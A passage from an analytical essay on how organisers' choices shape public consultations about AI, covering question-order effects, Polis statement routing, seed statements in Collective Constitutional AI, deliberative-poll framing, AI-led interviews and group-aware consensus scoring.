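where AB and BA apply both projections in the two possible orders, and the brackets mean the average for the person's initial state of belief. Swapping A and B leaves the expression unchanged, so the model predicts the same share of opposite answers in both orders. More conventional models of probability can be made to fit an order effect, but they don't generally require this equality.

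The prediction assumes that only the first answer changes the context for the second question, so it should fail if the survey supplies new information in between. It failed in a 1999 poll about whether two disgraced baseball players, Pete Rose and Shoeless Joe Jackson, should be eligible for the Hall of Fame. The interviewer explained the charges against each player just before asking about him, and opposite answers made up 34% of the total in one order and 19% in the other. Many survey questions about AI include an explanation, so the prediction will often not apply to them.

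The evidence for the rule is better than the evidence for the theory behind it. *Quantum Models for Psychological Measurements* (2014) shows that the standard quantum model can't explain both order effects and people's usual tendency to repeat an answer when they get the same question again. Ozawa and Khrennikov (2019), in *Application of Theory of Quantum Instruments to Psychology*, developed a more general version that allows for both. Designers can use the rule as a check without taking a side in this dispute. If the share of opposite answers differs clearly between the two orders, something other than the order has probably changed. For example, an explanation may have reached some people earlier than others.

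### What randomising the order does

The standard precaution is to show each participant the items in a random order. No item benefits from always coming first, and on average every item follows every other item equally often. Pew randomizes many of its lists and says that this spreads the bias without eliminating it.

If interviewers had randomised the order of the two questions about reporters, about 55% of people would have agreed to admit the Communists, the average of the 37% and 73% who agreed under the two orders. A newspaper could then have reported majority support, even though neither order produced a figure near 55%. The average also depends on how many people got each order. An even split treats the two questions equally, but it doesn't bring the result any closer to what people really think.

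Each person still answers in one order, so randomising doesn't remove the effect from anyone's answers. This matters if a company uses individual responses, for example to sort participants into groups with similar opinions. Two people with the same views could give different answers because only one of them saw the privacy item first. The software should record the order each person saw, so that an analyst can compare people who saw one item before another with people who saw them in the reverse order.

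Randomising a long list may weaken some order effects as well as spreading them. With 20 items in random order, any one item comes immediately before any other for only about one participant in 20. Kalton and Schuman report early evidence that the abortion effect disappeared when unrelated questions separated the two items, though they wanted to see this repeated. If other effects also depend on the items being next to each other, most participants would not be affected. But a fully shuffled list jumps between subjects, and Pew advises grouping questions by topic, as in a conversation. A reasonable compromise is to group the items into topic blocks, then shuffle the blocks and the items within each block.

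Some questions and answer options can't be shuffled. A question that asks people to explain their last answer has to follow that answer, and an item that mentions "these alerts" makes no sense before the alerts have come up. Statements also can't be shuffled when software chooses the next one from a participant's earlier votes, because the order then depends partly on the answers. Answers on a scale, such as "excellent" to "poor", have to stay in sequence, although Pew reverses some of its scales for half of the sample. Pew also puts open-ended questions about national problems near the beginning, because people who have just seen a list of issues are much more likely to mention those issues.

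### Extinction before or after everyday uses

Suppose a government asks 1,000 people two blocks of questions, one about everyday uses of AI, such as translation, route planning and reading medical scans, and the other about whether AI could cause human extinction. A random half get the extinction block first, and the other half get it second. Everyone is then asked whether AI will do more harm than good overall. The results below are invented.

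| Order | More harm than good |
|---|---|
| Extinction, everyday uses, overall question | 46% |
| Everyday uses, extinction, overall question | 56% |

The 10-point gap is larger than the margin of error of about 6 points. A designer would expect this gap if people answer based on whatever they thought about last. Combining the two halves gives 51%, and the government could announce that a majority expects harm. It would be more accurate to report that the figure was 46% or 56%, depending on which subject people had just considered.

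The gap could also have been in the opposite direction. People who had just answered several questions about extinction might have taken "overall" to mean everything except extinction, as some people seem to have done with young drivers. So the designer can't work out a correction in advance and has to ask the questions in both orders.

Asking the overall question first would keep both blocks from influencing the answers to it. Those answers would then reflect what people already associate with AI, which is probably the best basis for a headline figure. However, a week of news about a chatbot scandal could influence them as much as a block of questions. People who had answered "more harm" might also rate the everyday uses more harshly to stay consistent.

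The order of the blocks could also affect the answers within them. Respondents who have just answered questions about extinction may see a biased hiring tool as trivial. Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about existential risk did not make people rate immediate harms as less likely, but answering a block of questions may affect people differently from reading news.

Randomising the blocks would be a mistake if the extinction block opened by defining AI as "systems far more capable than today's". Half of the participants would then answer the questions on translation and route planning with that definition in mind, and the other half without it. Averaging their answers would hide the fact that the two halves had answered different questions. The designer should either give everyone the definition before the first block or make clear that it applies only to the questions on extinction.

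## Letting participants add statements

A designer can give up some control over the list by letting participants write statements for one another to judge. Salganik and Levy (2012), in *Wiki surveys*, modelled this format on Wikipedia. Later participants vote on what earlier ones wrote, so the organisers find out how many people share a view that they themselves hadn't thought of. An "other" box also collects new ideas, but only the analyst reads them.

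The organisers still have a lot of influence. They write the seed statements, which give the first visitors something to vote on, and they usually decide which contributions to admit. They also choose the software that determines what each person sees next.

### Seeds and contributed ideas in New York and at the OECD

Salganik and Levy built a website, All Our Ideas, that shows people two ideas at a time and asks which is better. In October 2010, the New York mayor's office used it to ask how to make the city greener, starting with 25 ideas from earlier meetings with residents. Over about four months, 1,436 people cast 31,893 votes and contributed 464 ideas. The office added 244 of these to the survey, rejecting those it considered inappropriate or duplicates. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, ran a similar survey on education. It started with 60 ideas, withdrew six, and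 added 231 of the 534 that participants contributed.

An idea's score is the estimated chance that a randomly chosen participant would prefer it to another random idea from the list. Participants had written eight of the ten highest-scoring ideas in New York and seven of the ten at the OECD. But they had also written most of the ideas on both lists, so these counts alone don't clearly show that their ideas did better than the officials' ideas.

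| | New York | OECD |
|---|---|---|
| Active seeds | 25 | 54 |
| Seeds in the top ten | 2 (8%) | 3 (6%) |
| Active contributed ideas | 244 | 231 |
| Contributed ideas in the top ten | 8 (3%) | 7 (3%) |

A seed idea was about twice as likely as a contributed idea to reach the top ten. Salganik and Levy found that contributed ideas scored lower on average than seeds, but their scores varied more. There were so many contributed ideas that some were bound to be very popular.

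Some of these ideas were new to the officials. One New York participant suggested plugging ships into the electricity grid in port so they don't run their engines, which involved both energy and freight, areas the office worked on separately. Other ideas were familiar but worded differently. The top idea in New York was to keep drinking water clean by banning fracking in the city's watershed, while the office would have written "protect the watershed". The participant's version is also a narrower proposal, so its score doesn't show how people would have voted on the office's version.

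The scores come from volunteers and also depend on the other ideas on the list. Adding 50 weak ideas would raise the score of every good one, because the list would then contain more ideas that it easily beats.

### How Polis chooses the next statement

Most wiki surveys about AI use Polis, an open-source platform that shows one statement at a time and lets people agree, disagree or pass. Participants can also write statements of up to 140 characters. The platform's developers, Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, write in *Polis* (2021) that they want to shift the power to set the agenda from the people who run a consultation to those who take part. They describe a 2015 consultation in Taiwan on regulating Uber, in which the same issue came up in several wordings. Opponents of Uber tended to reject the statement that taxi drivers "have bad manners", but they accepted that taxi services could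 improve. A fixed questionnaire with only the first wording would have missed that agreement.

Few people vote on everything. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, analysed 119 Polis conversations and found a median of 128 statements per conversation but only 32.5 votes per participant. The software therefore has to choose, and it gives each statement a priority:

priority = [ a × (1 − p) × (1 + E) × (1 + 2^(3 − N/5)) ]²

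N is the number of votes the statement has received. The estimated share of people who agree, a, is (agree votes + 1) / (N + 2), and p is the same calculation for passes. E measures how much the statement helps place people on a map of opinion, so it is high for statements that separate the opinion groups. The last term favours new statements, starting at 9 and falling towards 1 as votes come in. A statement's chance of appearing next is its priority divided by the total priority of all the statements the participant hasn't voted on.

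The table applies the formula to five statements that do nothing to separate the groups (E = 0).

| Votes so far | Priority |
|---|---|
| None | 5.06 |
| 10 agree | 6.35 |
| 5 agree, 5 disagree | 1.89 |
| 10 disagree | 0.05 |
| 10 pass | 0.0004 |

The statement with ten agree votes is 121 times as likely to appear next as the one with ten disagree votes. Gelauff calculates that after 30 votes the ratio would be 961 to 1. An evenly split statement can still be more likely to appear than either if it separates the groups, because an E of 1 would quadruple its priority to 7.6. Participants therefore mostly see statements that are new, popular or divisive.

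Polis rarely shows statements that participants often pass on. According to *Comment Routing*, a guide from the Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit behind Polis, frequent passes suggest that a statement is unclear or irrelevant. The guide adds that people still debate whether expert opinions also attract passes because of their technical language. This is a serious concern for AI, where the first ten people to see an important statement about testing or security may not understand it. The project's *Semi Randomly* notes that any admitted statement could still appear to any participant, but one with a priority of 0.0004 rarely will.

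Uneven exposure makes the results for some statements much less precise than for others. It also changes who votes on them, because low-priority statements mostly reach people patient enough to get through the rest. Early statements, including the seeds, also collect more votes because, as Small and colleagues acknowledge, people who arrive early miss later statements unless they come back.

All Our Ideas gives pairs with fewer votes a higher chance of appearing, because purely random selection would leave participants' ideas with fewer votes than the seed ideas. Another solution is to stop accepting statements at some point but let people continue voting. *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (2022), which develops a way to choose statements that fairly represent different groups even though nobody votes on everything, suggests this and says that Polis has done it before.

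Comparisons between Polis consultations also need to account for their dates, since Gelauff reports that a software bug made Polis choose statements with equal probability from March 2025 to July 2026. Across the 119 conversations, 29.4% of votes on the opening seeds were disagreements, compared with 17.0% of votes on participants' statements. Organisers may write more controversial statements, especially since Polis' *Seed Comments* recommends covering both sides of an issue. But the usual formula could also produce such a gap by hiding participants' statements that the first few readers disliked. If so, the gap should be smaller in conversations that ran during the bug.

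### How Collective Constitutional AI collected its statements

In 2023, Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) used Polis to draft a constitution, a list of written principles for training a chatbot. Anthropic's staff had written its existing constitution. The project recruited 1,002 American adults who were representative in age, gender, income and region (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024, *Collective Constitutional AI*). It admitted only people who had recently discussed generative AI with friends or family and had read news about it, so the results leave out people who weren't following the subject.

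Participants read that a team of AI researchers wanted a chatbot's rules to match the public's values. They then voted on statements that mostly began "The AI should". The team had debated until the launch whether to use All Our Ideas instead, and had built a prototype. The choice of tool may have affected how much consensus they found, because All Our Ideas shows ideas in pairs and participants can't simply agree with both.

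The researchers wrote 21 seed statements. Seven drew on Anthropic's existing constitution, including "The AI should not be threatening or aggressive". The other 14 included statements that the AI should be as helpful as possible and that it should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities. To get a varied set, they tagged candidates by whether they promoted or discouraged a behaviour and whether they concerned rights, existential risk or something potentially controversial.

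*Collective Constitutional AI* reports that in pilots without seed statements, participants were often confused and proposed statements outside the consultation's scope. However, Anthropic's blog post of the same title also attributes confusion in the pilots to the lack of screening questions. If some pilots lacked both, we can't tell from them how much the seed statements helped.

The researchers also changed Polis so that people had to cast 30 votes, or vote on every statement if there were fewer than 30, before they could add their own. This reduced duplicates and nonsense. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Both accounts give an average of 34 votes per person, although dividing the total by 1,002 people gives 38. The average may include participants whom the researchers later removed. Either way, many people can't have cast many more votes than the minimum.

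CIP moderated the contributions alone, using criteria it had agreed with Anthropic in advance. It removed statements that were hateful, nonsensical, duplicates, irrelevant or too badly phrased to understand, and rewrote others so it could keep them. That left 275 statements, roughly a quarter of the number submitted. New York had activated 53% of contributed ideas and the OECD 43%, but the figures alone aren't enough to tell whether CIP was stricter or received more duplicates.

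What the moderators considered relevant affected which issues other participants could vote on. They removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because changing the constitution couldn't enable the model to report anything. The same rule would exclude the emergency alert statement in the hypothetical chatbot consultation described earlier. But people's views on reporting crimes would be useful to a company that might one day connect its chatbot to email or a phone line. A designer could move such statements to a separate list instead of deleting them.

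The moderators also removed a proposal to restrict AI from people with criminal records. Anthropic says the moderators excluded statements that were about product capabilities rather than values, but that distinction is hard to apply. The final constitution includes an instruction to choose the response that is "as smart as possible", which sounds more like a capability than a value. Small and colleagues concede that moderation can introduce bias and that Polis relies on benevolent moderators. Gelauff adds that Polis doesn't tell participants whether a moderator has accepted their statement, so they have little chance to object.

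### Whether the seeds made a difference

Huang and colleagues think "it is unlikely that these seed statements made a material difference" to the final output, because 275 statements remained after moderation and only the first few voters were especially likely to see the seeds.

The numbers partly support this. The 21 seeds made up less than 8% of the 275 statements, compared with 17.6% in the median conversation that Gelauff studied. The seeds also had no obvious advantage in the vote. The researchers selected statements for the constitution by how much the opinion groups agreed on them, and a little under half of all statements passed the cutoff. Nine of the 21 seeds reappear in the final 75 principles, some of them merged with similar statements. None of the eight seeds tagged as potentially controversial reappear there.

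Participants also raised topics that no seed statement mentioned. For example, under the public constitution, the chatbot should be accessible to people with disabilities, promote good mental health and respect privacy.

The 30-vote rule weakens the argument about the first few voters, though. When the consultation opened, contributors had to vote on all 21 seeds before writing anything. This continued until moderators had admitted nine new statements, which brought the total to 30. The number of seeds people read before contributing then fell gradually. If Polis had chosen statements purely at random, the averages would have been:

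| Statements available | Seeds read before contributing |
|---|---|
| 30 or fewer | All of them |
| 50 | 12.6 |
| 100 | 6.3 |
| 275 | 2.3 |

Even with 275 statements available, about 92% of contributors would have read at least one seed statement. This estimate is rough because the actual formula for choosing which statements to show favoured new ones, which would lower the figure, and popular ones, which could raise it if some seeds were well liked. The seeds could also have influenced later participants indirectly, through the statements that early contributors wrote.

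The seeds could have affected the results by changing how people voted or what they thought to propose. Someone who has just read that the AI shouldn't endorse torture may vote differently on the next statement, as in the order effects found in fixed questionnaires. Seeds were a small share of the final list, and most participants saw them mixed in with many other statements, so their effect on votes may have been limited. Their small share is much less reassuring about proposals, because reading one seed is enough to give a participant an idea of what the organisers want.

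The researchers used seed statements to influence proposals by showing what a suitable statement looked like, and they believed this worked. Each example of a suitable format is also an example of a suitable subject. In *Facilitating a Polis Conversation*, an experienced facilitator compares seeds to the chalk lines on a playing field and recommends leaving gaps for people to fill. This is practical advice rather than experimental evidence, but it is consistent with the pilots.

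Participants don't always fill the gaps left by the seed statements. No seed statement mentioned children, and no principle in the public constitution does either, although Anthropic's own constitution calls for responses that would be unobjectionable if shared with children. Participants may have disagreed about children, or too few of them may have thought of the subject, as often happens with open questions, but we can't tell which from the final list.

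The seeds also affected the wording. Some participants proposed that AI should help "the human" as much as possible, but when the researchers merged similar statements, they kept the seed's version, which refers to "the user". A chatbot that helps its users may not help the other people its answers affect.

The seeds matter most when the public constitution is used as evidence of what the public thinks independently of Anthropic. Huang and colleagues found that the public constitution and Anthropic's shared about half of their concepts, and described the public one as largely "self-generated". But five of the seven seeds drawn from Anthropic's constitution appear in the public one, compared with four of the other 14. The instruction to choose the response that is "least threatening or aggressive" is identical in both. Five principles out of 75 can explain only a small part of the overlap,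 but those five aren't independent evidence that the public agrees with the company.

The paper also gives two examples of "conflicting public statements" that failed to win consensus. One puts the common good above individual preferences, and the other puts individual liberty above collective welfare. Both were seeds, so participants were disagreeing over statements the researchers had written.

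Overall, the claim is plausible for the way people voted but weakly supported for what they proposed. Outsiders can examine it only because the researchers published their seeds and data. *Understanding Americans' Views on AI*, a slide presentation by Kroner Dale, Narayanan and Megill, summarises a later consultation by the Polis team that is harder to check. More than 1,000 Americans cast 87,317 votes on about 150 seeds and 1,000 statements from participants, after moderators had removed another 300. The slides name privacy, regulation, misinformation, jobs and education among the topics participants considered most important, but they don't list the seeds, so readers can't tell whether participants or the organisers introduced these topics. Neither consultation gave different seeds to randomly chosen groups.

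### An experiment with two sets of seeds

An ordinary split ballot wouldn't work within a single Polis conversation, because each group would read and vote on statements written by the other. Researchers would have to compare whole conversations instead. Suppose they randomly assign 2,000 people to 20 separate conversations of 100. Ten conversations start with the 21 seeds from 2023. The other ten start with 21 seeds of similar length and style on subjects missing from the first set, such as children, privacy, loneliness and work.

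To measure how seeds affect what people propose, coders who don't know which seeds a conversation used would sort the contributed statements by topic. If people wrote about children far more often after reading a seed on children, the seeds changed what they proposed. Moderators would have to count duplicates instead of deleting them, because removing every contribution that resembled a seed could make the seeds' topics look unpopular.

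To measure the effect on votes, all participants would also judge the same 15 test statements, in random order, after their first 30 votes. Neither set of seeds would include these statements. Any difference in agreement between the groups, beyond what chance would produce, would have to come from what people had read earlier, including contributions inspired by the seeds.

A new sample would then vote on the statements participants added in all 20 conversations, without the seeds and with each statement shown equally often. Suppose a rule about children wins broad support in this final vote, but people proposed it only in the conversations with a seed about children. The choice of seeds would then have changed the outcome, even if it had no effect on the 15 test statements.

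The number of conversations matters more than the number of participants. If the share of statements on a topic typically varies by 10 percentage points between conversations with the same seeds, ten conversations per set give a margin of error of about 9 points on the difference between two sets (1.96 × 10 × √(2/10)). With only one conversation per set, researchers couldn't separate the effect of the seeds from that of an influential early contribution, even with thousands of participants.

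Researchers could also ask everyone in half of the conversations to write a statement before reading any. *Democratic classification of free-format survey responses with a network-based framework* (Kawamoto and Aoki, 2020) describes a survey in which people answer in their own words and then select similar answers from other respondents. Hiding other people's answers until respondents have written their own keeps the responses independent. In a consultation, this would show what people propose without seed statements to guide them.

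The pilots suggest that some of these people would be confused. The instructions could include examples from an unrelated subject, such as "The library should open on Sundays", to show the format without suggesting anything about AI. A designer who can't run the full experiment could still do this, and could take the seed statements from a source that others can check. For example, the seed statements on electoral reform on the Canadian site mydem0cracy.ca came from reports by members of parliament on their town hall meetings, according to the site's *Methodology* page.

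## Adding briefings, discussion and open interviews

People who vote on short statements usually spend a few seconds on each. Organisers can instead give participants information, time to argue with each other, or an interview in which they answer in their own words. This could help people notice what the organisers' categories leave out, but it could also make them rely more on those categories, because they may spend hours learning to think about AI in the organisers' terms.

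### Where the organisers' choices enter a deliberative poll

The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll to find out what the public would think about an issue if people could consider it under good conditions. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) describes Stanford's online version, in which small groups talk by video and software manages the queue of speakers. The organisers make a choice about the issues at every stage.

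| Stage | What participants do | What the organisers choose |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | Accept an invitation | How to describe the subject |
| First survey | Rate a set of proposals | The proposals and their wording |
| Briefing | Read arguments for and against each proposal | The facts and arguments |
| Small groups | Discuss the proposals in turn | The agenda and its order |
| Expert panel | Write and rank questions for experts | The experts |
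| Second survey | Rate the same proposals again | Whether to add new ones |

The software can also encourage a quiet participant to speak by suggesting an argument the group has hardly discussed. This helps the group cover both sides, but if the suggestions come from the briefing, they also steer the conversation back to arguments the organisers expected.

Participants have the most freedom when they write questions for the experts. But organisers settle the list of survey proposals before anyone has discussed it, because they can only measure how opinions changed if the second survey repeats the first. If every group asked who is liable when a chatbot gives dangerous advice, the concern would appear in the transcripts but not in the headline results. Organisers could add a question on liability to the second survey and also put it to a control group of people who answer both surveys but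 don't deliberate. They could then compare the two groups' answers, even without a "before" figure.

People do change their minds in these events. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* (2025) reports that after 962 Americans deliberated in a poll about climate and energy, their answers changed significantly on 66 of the 72 propositions the organisers had chosen.

How a discussion is moderated may matter less than one would expect. Gelauff and colleagues describe a Finnish experiment that randomly assigned people to meet with a human moderator, either in person or by video, or to use the Stanford platform without one. Opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three groups. Only the format differed, so the experiment didn't test the effect of a different briefing.

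### When discussion removes a framing effect

In 2003, James Druckman and Kjersten Nelson published an experiment on a proposal to reform American campaign finance. Participants read an article that presented the reform either as a threat to free speech or as a way to curb special interests. Among people who only read an article, support differed depending on which one they had read. The same difference appeared among people who then discussed the reform with others who had read the same article, but not among people whose discussion groups mixed readers of the two articles.

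The mixed groups had still heard only two frames, so their views were not necessarily unframed. A third frame, such as whether the reform would protect politicians already in office, might have shifted all their views.

A deliberative poll resembles both kinds of group, since its randomly sampled participants hold different views but all read the same briefing. Most participants arrive with competing frames of their own on taxes or abortion, but many will have none on chatbot design, so the briefing may supply most of what a group discusses.

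Aubin Calvert and Mark Warren argued in 2014 that well-designed citizen panels can overcome frames. On their account, frames do the most damage when one dominates public debate and people don't realise they could see the issue differently. Panel organisers can counter this because they control who takes part, what information people get and how the discussion runs. They can present several ways of understanding the issue and ask participants to compare them, rather than choosing the frame that will win people over.

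The argument is persuasive about what a panel could do, and Druckman and Nelson's mixed groups support it. But it depends on the organisers finding the competing frames, since participants may not produce them unaided. *Framing for Democracy* (Kadlec, Sprain and Carcasson, 2012) compared students with different amounts of practice in deliberation and found that those with more practice were better at reframing an issue, but few people in a random sample will have had that practice.

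Organised discussion may not be necessary. *Deliberation and Framing* argues that people can get much of its benefit by thinking through the alternative frames that competing political parties offer. If so, a designer with a small budget might do nearly as well by putting two or three rival descriptions of an issue into an ordinary survey. The parties would help less with an AI policy on which they haven't yet taken sides.

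### The briefing as a frame

Barisione (2012) makes the opposing case in *Framing a Deliberation. Deliberative Democracy and the Challenge of Framing Processes*. He examined Tomorrow's Europe, a deliberative poll that brought 367 people from 27 countries to Brussels in 2007. Of the dozens of opinions it measured, views on raising the retirement age changed most, with opposition falling from 66% to 42%.

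The briefing on pensions opened by describing the problem as an ageing population that would become too expensive to support, and both facts it highlighted were about that problem. It looked balanced because it set out four approaches, with arguments for and against each in two columns. But only the last four of its 18 arguments raised matters such as fairness to people who had worked hard or the strain of physical jobs. Barisione concludes that the document presented later retirement as an unavoidable sacrifice, although no single argument in it was unfair.

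He also objects to the categories. Only one of the four approaches, "demographic solutions", placed no burden on pensioners. It combined a higher birth rate, more immigration and more movement of workers within the European Union. If the organisers had listed those separately, three of the six approaches would have placed no burden on pensioners, instead of one of four.

Barisione distinguishes counterarguments from counterframes. In the hypothetical chatbot consultation described earlier, a briefing on emergency alerts might include the argument that they save lives and the counterargument that some would be false alarms. Both concern how well the alerts work. A counterframe would shift the debate to whether a company should monitor private conversations for signs of danger at all. A briefing could omit that question even if it gave many arguments on each side.

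Barisione's analysis is good evidence that a balanced layout can hide a one-sided description of the problem, but much weaker evidence that the description changed anyone's mind. Participants may have changed their views because they learned that there would be fewer workers for each pensioner, which is a good reason to reconsider. He accepts that only an experiment designed for the purpose could separate the two explanations. He also chose the question with the largest shift and then looked for a frame that could explain it. His case would be stronger if he had shown that opinions shifted less on subjects with a more varied briefing.

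He proposes that, before writing anything, the organisers ask unions, companies, academics and campaigners how each would define the problem. They then sort the replies into a few frames and make sure that each frame has a speaker on the expert panel and a place in the briefing. A company consulting the public on AI would have to invite people who reject its account of what the consultation is about. In Brussels, the organisers consulted members of only four of the European Parliament's eight political groups on the draft.

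### What changed in the Meta forums

Meta's 2023 forum on chatbots followed a larger one in 2022 on safety in the metaverse, a network of shared virtual spaces. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) compared participants in both forums with control groups who answered the same two surveys without a briefing or discussion.

They wanted to know whether deliberation changes who agrees with whom, or just moves everyone in the same direction. Their measure, Kendall's τ (tau), compares every possible pair of participants on each question:

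τ = (pairs that kept their order − pairs that swapped) / all pairs

If Ana supported a proposal more than Ben did before the forum and still did afterwards, that pair kept its order. τ is 1 if nobody changes places and 0 if half of the pairs swap. On the median question in 2022, τ was 0.248 for people who deliberated and 0.296 for controls. In 2023 the figures were 0.327 and 0.385. The table shows the share of pairs that swapped, which is (1 − τ)/2.

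| | 2022, deliberated | 2022, control | 2023, deliberated | 2023, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 6,342 | 6,101 | 1,529 | 1,094 |
| Pairs that swapped (median question) | 38% | 35% | 34% | 31% |
| Questions on which opinions spread out | 28 of 71 | 2 of 71 | 4 of 44 | 1 of 44 |
| "No opinion" answers before | 7.3% | 9.4% | 9.2% | 8.3% |
| "No opinion" answers after | 3.3% | 7.6% | 5.9% | 8.2% |

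The difference is very consistent but small, at two or three extra swaps in every hundred pairs. On 69 of the 71 questions in 2022 and 41 of the 44 in 2023, τ was lower among the people who deliberated. Most of the reordering happened among people who only answered the survey twice. Some of that comes from the way Goyal and colleagues broke ties between people with the same score. The rest is what Zaller and Feldman's theory would predict, since people who answer from whatever comes to mind will often answer differently the next time.

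Goyal and colleagues take the extra swaps as a sign that participants reconsidered their views. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that they escaped the organisers' framing. Suppose three people rate a proposal 3, 5 and 7 out of 10, and a slanted briefing raises each rating by two points. The order stays the same, so τ is 1 and doesn't reveal the slant. Now suppose the briefing persuades only the first person, whose rating rises from 3 to 8. Two of the three pairs swap, and the result looks like independent thought. The measure can't distinguish the effect of a good argument from that of a biased one. The controls don't help, because they had no briefing. A test of the framing would need a third group that deliberated with a different briefing.

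The agenda also limited what participants could change their minds about. Seven of the eleven items in 2022 were about recording video, detecting speech or using moderators to deal with bullying. A participant who came to think that the police should handle harassment, or that Meta should design the spaces differently, could tell the group, but the results would reflect that view only if one of the 71 questions covered it. In 2023 the six topics included how human-like chatbots should be, what sources they should use and how far they should adapt to each user. None of the six headings mentions children, privacy or jobs.

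The fall in "no opinion" answers suggests that people learned enough to form a view. It also means that fewer people gave an answer that might have meant the question made no sense to them.

Goyal and colleagues looked for the causes of opinion change in a third event, in which 617 people from American colleges discussed political and economic reforms in 116 groups. An AI model scored each statement from 0 (opposed to the proposal) to 2 (in favour). When a group's average score was one point higher, its members' support rose by about 1.6 points more on a ten-point scale, and by about 1.2 points more among those who never spoke on the subject. The link was stronger where speakers backed up their views with examples, but no stronger where their arguments were new to the group. This is a correlation, and Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that the briefing might have changed people's opinions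 before they voiced them in the discussion.

People may not need to discuss proposals with each other for their opinions to move in the same direction as in a deliberative poll. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) randomly assigned 4,088 Americans to chat with one of six AI models, either about proposals from earlier deliberative polls or, as a control, about travel. Proposals that had gained support in the polls, which included Meta's 2023 forum, also tended to gain it after a chat of about ten minutes. The travel group showed no such pattern, so reading the proposals twice can't explain it. The chats did not bring Democrats and Republicans closer together, whereas the polls had narrowed the gap between them by about 0.3 points out of 10.

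One explanation is that the best arguments about these proposals are easy to find, whether from an expert panel or a chatbot. Another is that briefing writers and AI models draw on much of the same mainstream writing and share its frames. Hewitt and colleagues use deliberative polls as a standard for judging whether an AI model's influence is legitimate. If Barisione is right about briefings, a model could meet that standard by repeating the organisers' frame.

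### Interviews led by AI systems

An open interview has no briefing and no list of proposals to rate. Interviews used to be too expensive for large consultations, but AI systems can now conduct thousands at once. Anthropic tested an interviewer built on its model Claude with 1,250 professionals: 1,000 from the general workforce, 125 scientists and 125 creative workers. It then interviewed 80,508 people in 159 countries and 70 languages for *What 81,000 people*.

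Anthropic still chose the starting questions. Its AI interviewer asked everyone the same prepared questions about what they hoped AI would do for them and what they would rather it didn't do, then based its follow-ups on their answers. "What do you want from AI?" invites people to describe a use for it, so someone whose main concern is a data centre planned for their town may not think to mention that. Yeager and colleagues got very different answers by rewording a single open question, and a larger sample would not reduce that kind of effect. The sample may also lean towards people who are comfortable with AI, since others are less likely to agree to be interviewed by it.

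Some AI interviews open differently for different people. For OpenResearch's *Can AI help surveys keep up with how people work today*, the interviewer asked people with one job about their current work, gig workers about the past three months, and people with several jobs about the one they considered most important. This makes the conversation more natural, but differences between the groups' answers could come from the different openings. An interview can also use fixed categories, such as the four priorities per topic in the Google DeepMind budget study.

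Follow-up questions can steer people further. If a participant doesn't want a chatbot to "know everything about me", the interviewer could ask who might misuse the information, which leads towards crime and surveillance. It could also ask what would make the participant comfortable sharing it, which leads towards product features and assumes that something would. Both questions are reasonable, but thousands of small choices like this could change which concerns appear most common.

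Suppose 20% of people bring up privacy themselves. The interviewer asks half of the others about it, and half of those say it worries them. Analysts who counted both groups together would report that 40% of people raised privacy as a concern, double the share who mentioned it unprompted. To prevent this, the software can record who mentioned each subject first, and analysts can keep the two counts separate when they sort the answers into themes.

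There is some evidence that a chatbot's questions affect the data. *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (Sepulvado, 2026) reports a web survey experiment with 1,800 people in which chatbots asked respondents to elaborate and sorted their answers into categories during the conversation. The answers were more detailed and informative, though people enjoyed the survey slightly less. The chatbots classified answers moderately well, but some errors arose because respondents tended to agree with the chatbots' classifications. The same agreement bias occurs with lists of statements, but it is a particular problem here because asking people to confirm a summary of their views looks like a safeguard. An interviewer could instead offer two different summaries and ask which is closer, or ask what the summary got wrong.

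It is less clear whether people tell a chatbot the same things they would tell a person. Melancon (2026), in *Companies are screening job candidates with AI. Does it work?*, reports a study which found that AI interviewers change how job candidates behave and can't detect when candidates exaggerate. Participants in a consultation usually don't have a job candidate's strong reason to exaggerate, but they might soften their criticism of AI when an AI system asks the questions, or speak more freely because no human is listening. A company could test this by giving the same opening question to three random groups, one interviewed by a chatbot, one by a person, and one given only a blank box to fill in.

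AI systems can also mediate between participants. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) discusses a system that reads people's written opinions on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and drafts a statement the group might accept. The system then revises the draft in response to participants' criticism, which can change almost any word of the statement but not the question.

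## Grouping and selecting the answers

Organisers create a second taxonomy when they sort the answers. Suppose a participant in the chatbot consultation writes, "I don't want it calling the police on my son. He's autistic and says alarming things." An analyst could file this under false alarms, policing, disability or privacy. If the report covers only the five most common themes, that choice may determine whether the concern appears in it.

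After participants vote on hundreds of statements, a company that wants a short list of rules must decide which statements mean the same thing, how to score them and where to end the list. Participants see the categories used for the questions because they answer those questions, but they rarely see how the statements are grouped afterward.

### From votes to 95 ideas

In Collective Constitutional AI, participants voted on 275 statements, which Huang and colleagues turned into a constitution of 75 principles. They wanted rules that people with different outlooks could support, so they first grouped the participants by how they had voted. Polis places people who vote alike close together on a two-dimensional map, and k-means clustering then divides the map into groups. This produced two groups, of 708 and 386 people. The total exceeds the 1,002 participants they report, perhaps because Polis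 also counted people they later removed.

They then gave each statement a score called group-aware consensus:

score = P₁ × P₂ × … × Pₖ,

where P₁ is the estimated share of the first group that would agree with the statement, and k is the number of groups. If 95% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller one agree, the score is 0.95 × 0.40, or 0.38. A statement that 76% of each group supports scores 0.58. Both have the support of about 76% of all participants, so a simple count would rank them equally.

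A statement is penalised if one opinion group dislikes it, even if most participants support it, so *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) isn't quite right to describe the process as "a kind of rule by the majority". However, the score gives little protection to a minority spread evenly across the groups. If disabled people made up 10% of each group and all opposed a statement that everyone else supported, the statement would still score 0.81.

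To decide how many public statements to keep, the researchers counted 95 separate ideas in Anthropic's own constitution and went down the ranked list of statements until they had 95 ideas there as well. This put the cutoff at a score of 0.723. They hadn't changed the training method and thought it was more likely to work on a list of similar length and density. Matching the lists also made the two resulting models easier to compare.

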